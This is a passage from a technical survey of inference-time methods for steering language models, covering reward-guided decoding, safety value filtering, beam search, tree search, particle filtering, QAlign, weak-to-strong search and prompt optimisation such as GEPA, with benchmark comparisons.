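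Xu and colleagues proved that rewards restricted to this form can, in principle, produce any tilted distribution that an unrestricted reward can. Exponentiating any reward and dividing by the sum over all responses gives a probability distribution. Its logarithm differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt, which leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. But the theorem concerns scores for whole responses. The token rule includes the next token's reward and omits the average effect of all later tokens, so in general it only approximates the tilted distribution.

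In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the method clearly outperformed earlier forms of guided decoding and matched DPO. A reward model with seven billion parameters could also guide a base model with 70 billion, so the larger model did not need to be trained. To balance several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the program multiplies in one reward model for each aim and adjusts the exponents for each user. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate models with a single one that takes the user's preferences into account. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM does this by combining parts of the reward model's parameters in proportion to those preferences.

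Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward model keeps the ordinary architecture and adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls the score after each token towards the final score, and the other towards the score one token later. These penalties correspond to the two ways Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, while accuracy on complete ones stayed at about 93.5 percent. Much of the earlier weakness on unfinished responses therefore came from how the reward model was trained rather than from a lack of information in the text.

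Small models benefited less. At 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy halfway through a response rose only from 52.3 to 57.6 percent. A rival model trained with a DPO-style objective, which also builds its score from token log-probabilities, reached 75.3 percent, but its accuracy on complete responses fell from 86.5 to 79.8 percent. Nikulkov found that the intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score, because that score depends on which model writes the rest of the response and the training data did not come from any particular base model. Nikulkov applied the model to finding errors in worked solutions and to reinforcement learning, so its benefit for guided decoding is still an inference.

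### Choosing among short blocks

Mudgal and colleagues had more success using their value function to compare longer pieces of text. In blockwise selection, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest value. It repeats this until the response ends. Blocks of a few dozen tokens fall between choosing among K sampled next tokens (M = 1) and best-of-K (M equal to the length of the whole response).

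Because blockwise selection chooses among candidates several times per response, it reached about the same response length and KL divergence with K = 6 as best-of-50. It also shortens the wait, because a user can start reading after the first block. The divergence grows with the number of blocks, and its upper bound is the best-of-K bound multiplied by that number. Four blocks at K = 6 could move the output by up to 3.8 nats, compared with 0.96 for best-of-6.

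On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection substantially outperformed token-level guidance, but best-of-n with the full reward model was better for a given divergence. Shorter blocks generally did worse. One would expect this from a noisy value function, since two continuations that differ by 32 tokens usually differ more in quality than two that differ by one. The value function also worked on a larger base model without retraining. Choosing blocks by value is closely related to beam search, which keeps several partial responses instead of one.

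### Filtering out unsafe tokens

Reweighting changes the probabilities of all tokens, even when the response would have been fine without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces reweighting with a cutoff, c. A value function estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. The program draws a token from the base model and accepts it if the estimate is at least c; otherwise it draws again. If a whole batch of candidates fails, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

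This design allows a guarantee about unnecessary interventions. Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely with probability P, and the value function is exact. Among its safe responses, the fraction whose value ever dips below c is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − P) / P].

With P = 0.9, a cutoff of 0.5 would disturb at most 11 percent of safe responses, and a cutoff of 0.1 at most 1.2 percent. The proof does not hold for a learned value function, so Einbinder and colleagues set the cutoff using a separate sample of safe responses, which restores control over the error rate.

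The experiments compared the filter with exponential reweighting on three datasets of safety-related conversations, first with the original value estimates and then with random noise added to them. The noise had a standard deviation twice as large as the estimates' own variation within a response.

| Harmless responses | Base model | Reweighting | Filter | Reweighting, noisy values | Filter, noisy values |
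|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 89.5% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is large. To match the two methods, the experimenters used the weakest reweighting from their main tests, which may explain part of that gap. The same Llama model both labelled the value function's training data and judged the results. The filter's clearer advantage is that its responses stayed closer to what the base model would have written.

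### Rewriting the end of a response

A program can avoid scoring prefixes altogether by revising complete responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, did this with pretrained models that had no instruction training, and which often continue a question as if it were a web page instead of answering it. Their energy-based decoding works as follows:

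1. Sample four responses and start from the one with the highest score.
2. Cut the current response at a randomly chosen block boundary and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new response. If it scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower by d standard deviations (measured on the first four scores), keep it with probability exp(−3.5d).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 12 revisions.

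A revision that is one standard deviation worse is accepted 3 percent of the time. The base model writes the new endings, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, and with endless revisions the procedure would sample from the tilted distribution. Twelve revisions from a selected starting text only approximate that distribution.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by a language model, the method raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5. Power Sampling, which sharpens the model's own probabilities without a reward model, reached 29.2. The gain depended on what the base model could already do, and Llama-3-8B rose only from 1.5 to 3.9. For Qwen3-8B-Base, each open-ended question took 415 seconds instead of 21. Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a best-of-n baseline that uses the same amount of computation, so it doesn't show whether revising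 is better than drawing more samples.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Guidance can therefore use a rough draft of the entire response. The program fills the gaps provisionally, scores the draft with the reward model, and computes how the score would change with each token's logits. It then shifts the logits to raise the score. This requires access to the reward model's internals, and repeating it for every token is slow.

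Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (*FastGuide*, 2026) found that a program can compute this shift once and reuse it for a group of up to eight tokens. It cannot safely reuse the language model's own probabilities, because guidance makes tokens chosen at the same time clash more often, raising the share of prompts with at least one incompatible pair from 58 to 90 percent. *FastGuide* therefore updates the probabilities after each token, recomputing only nearby positions, and postpones any token whose prediction has become uncertain.

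The table gives results for the Dream-7B model on JudgeBench, a set of difficult prompts. Each method generated four responses per prompt, and the table reports the reward of the best one.

| | Reward | Separate judge (1 to 5) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 without guidance | 1.52 | 3.97 | 10.8 |
| Guidance recomputed for every token | 2.53 | 4.05 | 37.3 |
| FastGuide | 2.08 | 4.02 | 9.6 |

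Across three benchmarks and two models, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as full guidance. Guidance improved the separate judge's scores in the table only slightly, given their standard errors of 0.03.

### Cost per token and strength of guidance

For ordinary language models, the added computation depends on how many candidates need a score and on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. Khanov and colleagues' method runs the reward model once for each candidate. With ten candidates, generation with a 2.7-billion-parameter model took 1.9 times as long. Deng and Raffel's reward model reads text only from left to right, so it can store its earlier computations and process just the new token. Guidance took 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary generation for GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times as much for LLaMA 65B, which is far larger than the reward model. The stored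 computations take up memory, so a processor can generate fewer responses at once. Xu and colleagues' model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass per token.

Stronger guidance also magnifies errors in the value estimates. Einbinder and colleagues proved that if the estimates are off by at most η, exponential reweighting can misplace at most tanh(η/2β) of the next token's probability. For an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 1 percent at β = 5 and 46 percent at β = 0.1, and it applies separately to each of the hundreds of tokens in a response.

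In Deng and Raffel's experiments, stronger guidance reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. When Khanov and colleagues increased the weight on the reward model, the reward of the finished responses rose at first and then fell, and large weights made responses less relevant to the prompt. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward. The program chose the tokens that scored best at each step, but the same reward model gave the finished responses lower scores. This differs from reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising.

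## Searching over partial responses with beams, trees and particles

A program that follows one partial response at a time cannot go back when an early choice turns out badly. Beam search, tree search and sequential Monte Carlo keep several partial responses and devote more computation to the promising ones. Researchers have tested them mostly on mathematics problems, where solutions divide naturally into steps and the final answer is easy to check. All three methods need scores for unfinished solutions, usually from a process reward model.

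### Labels for intermediate steps

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. These labels can come from people, who mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Human labels are expensive, and they cover only the kinds of mistakes made by the model that wrote the solutions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public dataset of human labels for GPT-4's solutions, and applied it to Google's PaLM 2. Its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-n, which they attributed to the difference between the two models' solutions. A step can also be correct but useless, because it leads to a dead end.

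The other source of labels is completion success rates. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. This method needs no human labelling, and a model trained on these labels estimates the expected reward of a prefix. Snell and colleagues switched to this method for their experiments.

Labels based on completion rates can be wrong. If each completion from a step has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, all eight in a batch will fail 43 percent of the time, and the step will appear unable to lead to a correct answer. A flawed step can get a good label if the model later corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) warns that a process reward model trained on one model's solutions often scores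 another's inaccurately. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of completion-based labels, was noisy and had no labels for some steps.

### Beam search

Snell and colleagues ran beam search as follows:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step of the solution.
2. Score each partial solution with the process reward model.
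3. Keep the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps for each survivor, which brings the total back to N, and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial solutions survive each round and each gets four continuations. If M = 1, nothing is dropped and the method becomes best-of-n.

The search ends with N complete solutions, many of which may share a final answer. The program adds up the scores of the solutions for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, the program returns 12.

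A variant called lookahead search generates k more steps from each candidate before scoring it, because a process reward model may score a solution more accurately when it is closer to complete. This multiplies the compute required by k + 1.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a partial solution that it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search stores every partial solution it has tried as a node in a tree, and can come back to any of them. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe a version that repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

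1. Select: starting from the prompt, move down the tree to a promising partial solution.
2. Expand: sample several next steps from the language model and add them as new nodes.
3. Evaluate: let the language model complete the solution from a new node, and score the result.
4. Back up: add the score to the running average of every node on the path, and increase their visit counts by one.

The selection rule has to balance nodes that have scored well against those that the program has hardly tried. A common choice is to pick the node with the highest value of

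average score + c √(log(visits to parent) / visits to node).

Suppose the program has made ten visits to a node with two children. Child A averages 0.6 over seven visits, and child B averages 0.5 over three. With c = 1, A gets 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B gets 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38, so the program tries B next.

The method became famous in board games, where making a move takes almost no computation. Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that a language model has to write new text for every expansion. Snell and colleagues argue that the random exploration mainly serves to learn a value function. Their reward model was already trained, so they used lookahead search as a stand-in for tree search.

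### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, replaces the fixed cut of beam search with a random draw. In each round, it extends every partial response, called a particle, by one step and gives it a weight. It then draws a new set of particles with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The formulas for guided decoding give the right weight. If W(s) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions of a prefix s, the weight for extending s to s′ is W(s′)/W(s). Over a whole response, the product of these ratios simplifies to exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the factor by which the tilted distribution changes the base model's probability. The intermediate terms also cancel when W is estimated, provided that the value for the complete response is the true exp(r(y)/β). Errors in the earlier estimates therefore do not change the target, but they increase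 the number of particles needed to approximate it.

Suppose the reward is pass or fail, so that W is the chance of a correct answer, and four particles have just been extended:

| Particle | Estimated value before | Estimated value after | Weight | Probability per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
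| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The program makes four draws with replacement and might get A, A, B and C. It would then drop D and continue the two copies of A separately. C has a lower weight than B mainly because its earlier value of 0.8 gave it extra copies in the previous round. C survives the draws 41 percent of the time, and A, the best particle, is lost 6 percent of the time. A beam search that keeps the two highest values would always drop C.

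Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied how accurate the values must be. The exact value of a prefix equals the average value one step later, and the Bellman error measures how far the estimates depart from this rule. They proved that if this error is at most of order 1/T for a solution of T steps, the computation needed for sampling grows polynomially with T. Without guidance on partial solutions, it can grow exponentially. The threshold depends on T because errors compound. A relative error of 10 percent per step can grow to a factor of about 14,000 over 100 steps, while an error of 1 percent stays below a factor of 2.72. They also proved that guiding a single particle without any correction cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the reward model is perfect.

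In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) used a simpler weight, the exponential of the process reward model's current score. This weight counts the scores of earlier prefixes again in every round, so the method favours solutions that score well throughout rather than only at the end.

With few particles, copies of one partial response that scores well early can replace the others. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the resampling probabilities more even when the particles lose variety, and adds a one-step look-ahead. This method outperformed standard particle filtering at every number of particles tested.

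### Sampling with QAlign

Beam search looks for the highest-scoring response, while sequential Monte Carlo draws approximate samples from the tilted distribution. Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is safer with an imperfect reward model, because one overrated response can become the maximum but barely changes the bulk of the distribution. More computation also brings a sampler closer to a fixed target, whereas a larger n keeps moving best-of-n further from the base model.

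Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, tested this with a method called QAlign, which needs no process reward model. Like energy-based decoding, it repeatedly has the base model rewrite the end of a complete response from a random position, then accepts or rejects the result. QAlign starts from a single ordinary draw, and after many revisions it takes a majority vote over the responses along the way. If y is the current response and y′ the revised one, the probability of accepting y′ is

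min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|},

where |y| is the length of the response. At β = 1, a new response of equal length that scores one point lower is accepted 37 percent of the time, and one that is twice as long 18 percent of the time. The length ratio is needed because any given position is less likely to come up in a longer response. QAlign needs no access to token probabilities, only a base model that can continue a given text. Faria and Smith set β so that the program accepted about half of the new responses. For open-ended tasks, they replaced the vote with the response that overlaps most with the others.

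They applied QAlign to Tülu 3 8B, an open instruction-tuned model, using the general-purpose reward model released with it. The table shows accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), school mathematics (GSM8K), misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Vote weighted by reward | QAlign | Majority vote after DPO training |
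|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Comparing QAlign with best-of-n is the wrong way to judge its sampler, because QAlign also gains from voting. A plain majority vote, which ignores the reward model, beats best-of-n by nearly nine points on average, and QAlign beats the majority vote by another five. QAlign's lead over the DPO-trained model comes entirely from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and it is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks.

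With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, best-of-n did better than QAlign at smaller sample budgets. As the budget grew towards 4,096 samples, best-of-n's error rate rose while QAlign's kept falling. But QAlign's revisions must run one after another, so a user waits much longer than if the same number of samples were drawn in parallel.

Sampling accurately from the tilted distribution doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In the Mont Blanc example, the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 gives the polished, wrong answer 66 percent of the time, so a majority vote over its samples would almost always return that answer. Choosing a β large enough for the quality of the scores protects against this.

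### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, built a score for partial responses out of two existing language models. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

r(y) = β log [q(y)/p(y)] + β log Z.

A model tuned on human preferences approximates q, and its untuned version is p. The tuned model's log-probability minus the untuned model's therefore acts as a reward, up to a constant. If the tuned model gives a piece of text a probability of 0.02 and the untuned model gives it 0.005, the text adds log 4 = 1.39 to the score.

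The difference can also score unfinished text. If the tuned model is optimal, the running total for a prefix equals the prefix's soft value divided by β, again up to a constant, so there is no need to train a value function. This equality assumes that the small tuned model will write the rest, but in weak-to-strong search a large model does.

The search keeps W partial responses. The large model writes K continuations of L tokens for each, and the search keeps the W continuations with the highest totals. The two small models need only the text as input, so they can guide a model that has a different vocabulary or that is available only through a commercial interface.

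On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zhou and colleagues used a pair of seven-billion-parameter models to guide much stronger ones. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4 to 37.9 percent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0 to 20.1 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models themselves won only about 10 percent of the time, but the direction in which tuning had changed their preferences was still useful for guiding the stronger models.

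### Comparisons at equal compute

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on high-school competition problems, using up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, while others had only one or two steps.

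On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. On moderately hard problems, it consistently beat best-of-n, probably because the base model rarely solves them on its own. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether guidance is worthwhile, even with the same pair of models. Puri et al. and Cinquin et al. both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its matching process reward model. In Puri et al.'s tests with 64 solutions per problem, particle filtering scored 87.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 85.4 percent for a parallel form of beam search and 83.0 percent for best-of-n. The gain was larger for weaker models, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rising from 58.6 percent with best-of-n to 74.4 percent with particle filtering.

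Cinquin and colleagues compared search methods on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 72.7 percent for best-of-8, 71.9 percent for the better of two beam searches and 71.2 percent for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, although the tree methods generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct 79.8 percent of the time, so better scoring alone could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by seven points.

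One likely reason for the disagreement is that MATH500 resembles the problems the reward model was trained on, while most of the 23 benchmarks do not. Cinquin and colleagues found that the model's scores matched correctness less closely on unfamiliar problems. The scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution, with a correlation of about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before that. Random resampling may also be less affected by such errors than a fixed cut, but neither study compared the two on the wider set of benchmarks.

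These budgets count generated text but leave out the computation needed to score it. Puri and colleagues, for example, used a seven-billion-parameter reward model to guide models as small as one billion parameters. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, with beam search, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. This shows a large gain over a single attempt, but a gain over best-of-n is harder to achieve.

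Yu and colleagues compared beam search with plain repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. They used two kinds of scorer, a process reward model and a value model trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost on competition problems, from the easiest level to the hardest.

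| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished solutions. Beam search also generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished, so it used more computation and still did worse. Coverage favours variety, and it matters most when a proof checker or a set of tests can recognise the correct solution. Without such a check, someone who needs a single answer would still have to pick the correct solution out of the 32.

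### How early pruning loses correct solutions

To find out why the searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution up to 16 times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures with the value model, the search had generated at least one valid partial solution but then discarded all the valid ones. Repeated sampling cannot fail this way, because it completes every attempt.

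Pruning errors are permanent, so they accumulate as the response gets longer. If each round has a 5 percent chance of dropping the last valid partial solution, only 36 percent of searches still have one after 20 rounds. Joo and Klabjan proved a general version of this result. A wider beam reduces the risk because more wrong candidates have to outscore all the valid ones, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Generating more candidates at each step makes it more likely that a valid one is present, but it also gives the reward model more wrong ones to overrate.

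Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimated when the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose one of n candidates is correct and is better than the others by Δ, and each score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates gains roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from the noise. This equals Δ when

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. The formula is conservative because beam search keeps several candidates and more than one may be correct.

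One beam search experiment used 5,975 questions from ten subjects. It kept up to four partial solutions at a time, with four continuations of each at the widest setting. When a process reward model scored the partial solutions, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 51.2 percent for a Mistral model and from 71.7 to 75.1 percent for a Qwen model. When the score was the language model's own confidence in its text, the widest beam lowered Mistral's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and left Qwen's unchanged. These results show that the choice of scorer matters. They don't show that beam search beats best-of-n, because the baseline was a single attempt.

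One remedy is to rely less on the scores. Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed cut with a random draw that favors higher-scoring candidates. In the most random version, a candidate with a perfect score was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero. This nearly random draw still kept a valid partial solution more often than taking the value model's top eight out of 64 did, by 6 percentage points on competition mathematics and 11 on difficulty levels absent from training. This is probably because the top eight tend to share the same mistake.

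Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty for similarity when choosing which partial solutions to keep. Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.88, and a different one scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two, but with a strong enough penalty it keeps the 0.90 and the 0.80. Without retraining, the penalty improved guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

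Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, instead use more of the budget on the opening of a response. Their AdaBeam is a beam search whose width shrinks from block to block. The first step generates as many candidate blocks as its width, and each later step generates the previous width times the new one. A constant width of 3 over four steps therefore requires 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 blocks of text, while widths of 6, 3, 2 and 1 require 6 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 32. AdaSearch also uses more of the budget on early blocks, but keeps only one partial response.

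With GPT-4.1 as the judge, AdaSearch had a higher win rate against the base model than best-of-30 did at the same budget in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics, the win rates were 77 percent for AdaSearch and 54 percent for best-of-30. Many of the other gaps were only a few points, which could be chance with 300 prompts per task. Three of the four tasks were about harmlessness or positive sentiment. In those tasks, the first sentence often determines whether a response refuses or what tone it takes, so an early score is more informative than it would be in a long proof.

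## Optimising prompts with language models as proposers

Best-of-n, beam search and tree search run a new search for each question. Prompt optimisation instead searches once, in advance, for an instruction that the base model receives with every question of the same kind. A language model called the proposer, which can be the base model or a stronger one, writes the candidate instructions.

### The objective

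Let c be the text of the instruction and x a user's input. The base model draws its response y from p(y | c, x), and the search looks for the c with the highest average score over N inputs:

S(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[r(xᵢ, y)], with y drawn from p(y | c, xᵢ).

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state this objective for programs that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. They also limit the number of rollouts, each of which is one run of the program on one input, including the scoring.

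The score can come from known answers, an automatic check, a language-model judge or a learned reward model. A learned reward model's zero point can differ between inputs, but this doesn't affect the comparison if every candidate prompt runs on the same inputs, because all the average scores shift by the same amount. The shifts can differ when candidates run on different inputs, so those averages are not directly comparable.

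Small samples also make the best-scoring prompt look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and the program tests each on 50 questions. The standard error is 7 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best score will be about 63 percent on average. A fair evaluation therefore needs questions that were not used to choose the prompt.

A reusable prompt spreads the cost of the search over all later use. GEPA, a method described below, spent 6,871 rollouts on one task. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra responses per question, so it overtakes that total after 459 questions. (This leaves out the proposer's own calls and the cost of reading a longer prompt.)

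Rewriting the prompt for each query can fit the instruction to the question, but it adds work for every query. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) mentions two trained systems that do this. Advisor Models appends advice to each question, and Prompt-R1 prompts the answering model over several turns.

### The propose-and-test loop

Most methods for finding a reusable prompt follow the same loop:

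1. Propose: show a language model some information about the task and ask for new instructions.
2. Run: have the base model answer a set of inputs with each instruction.
3. Score: average the scores of the responses.
4. Keep: retain the best instruction or a group of good ones.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in what the proposer sees and which candidates the program keeps. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) shows the proposer a few worked examples, has it propose instructions that would produce them, and keeps the candidate that does best on validation questions. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports that APE's optional further rounds of search stopped helping after a few repetitions, and that its developers left them off by default.

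OPRO adds a history of earlier instructions and their scores, which the proposer uses to try to write better ones. If instructions that ask for step-by-step working have scored well, the proposer can write more like them. The scores come from known answers and don't show why an instruction failed.

TextGrad revises prompts using written criticism. A language model reads a response and its evaluation and describes what went wrong, then another call revises the prompt to address the criticism. The name compares this criticism to a gradient, which a training algorithm uses to decide how to adjust a model's weights. Unlike gradient-guided token search, a method from research on adversarial attacks, TextGrad calculates no derivatives. It always revises the highest-scoring prompt so far, which can leave the search stuck on one approach.

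### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also revises prompts in response to written feedback, but it keeps several different prompts in play. It starts with a program containing simple prompts and splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. After scoring the starting program on the whole selection set, it repeats these steps:

1. For each selection example, find the candidates with the highest score on it. Remove any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.
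2. Draw one of the remaining candidates, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score.
3. Choose one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
4. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the full transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluation.
5. Give the current prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what caused the successes and failures and writes a new prompt.
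6. Run the revised candidate on the same batch. Discard it if the average score has not improved.
7. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The table shows how steps 1 and 2 work for three candidates and four questions, with 1 for a correct answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Chance of revision |
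|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

Prompts B and C have the same average. A dominates C, but B stays because it is the only one that answers question 4. A method that always revised the best prompt would never return to B.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by changing only how GEPA chooses candidates. Across four tasks with the Qwen3 8B model, the average score rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's rule, 6.1 when the program always revised the best prompt, and 5.1 with a beam of four.

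An optional step called Merge combines candidates that have improved different prompts in the same program. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by a further point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two points. The developers attribute the drop to the timing of the merges and the share of the budget they used.

One of the test programs runs two document searches to answer a question. The starting instruction for its second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced this with an instruction to write a query for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first summary gave the population of a small parish but the question asked about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

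A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per rollout, but a transcript or a compiler's error message can identify the mistake. With a standard reward model, GEPA could still use the transcripts, but it would lose the evaluator's explanation unless a judge supplied one. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used GEPA with a language-model judge. Gemini 3 Flash both scored answers from 0 to 5 and wrote the prompt revisions, so the judge and the proposer could miss the same mistakes.

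### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

The main comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to each input and adjusts the model's weights to make those that score above the group's average more likely. It received 24,000 rollouts per task. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | What supplies the score | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
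|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | Known answers | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | Known answers | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | Automatic checks | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA, protecting private details | Language-model judge | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Known answers | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
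| LiveBench-Math | Known answers | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

None of the six tasks used a learned reward model. GEPA's average lead of about six points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, and its lead on the other four tasks averages less than one point. The programs for HotpotQA and HoVer run several searches, so a good prompt can state each step's job directly, while GRPO has to learn it from scores. GRPO was better on AIME by six points, but that is less than two problems on a 30-problem exam.

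Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA ran before finding its best prompt, not the ones it ran afterwards. Over complete runs, GEPA used 3.4 to 13 times fewer. It used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the selection set, and reached its best performance with 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback examples.

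The GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), but training all the weights gave a similar result. The budget of 24,000 rollouts is a more serious limitation, since recent projects often train with up to hundreds of thousands, as the GEPA paper notes. The experiment therefore shows that GEPA learns more from a few thousand rollouts than GRPO does from 24,000, but it doesn't show which would do better with a much larger budget.

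On GPT-4.1 Mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, so each query cost less to process.

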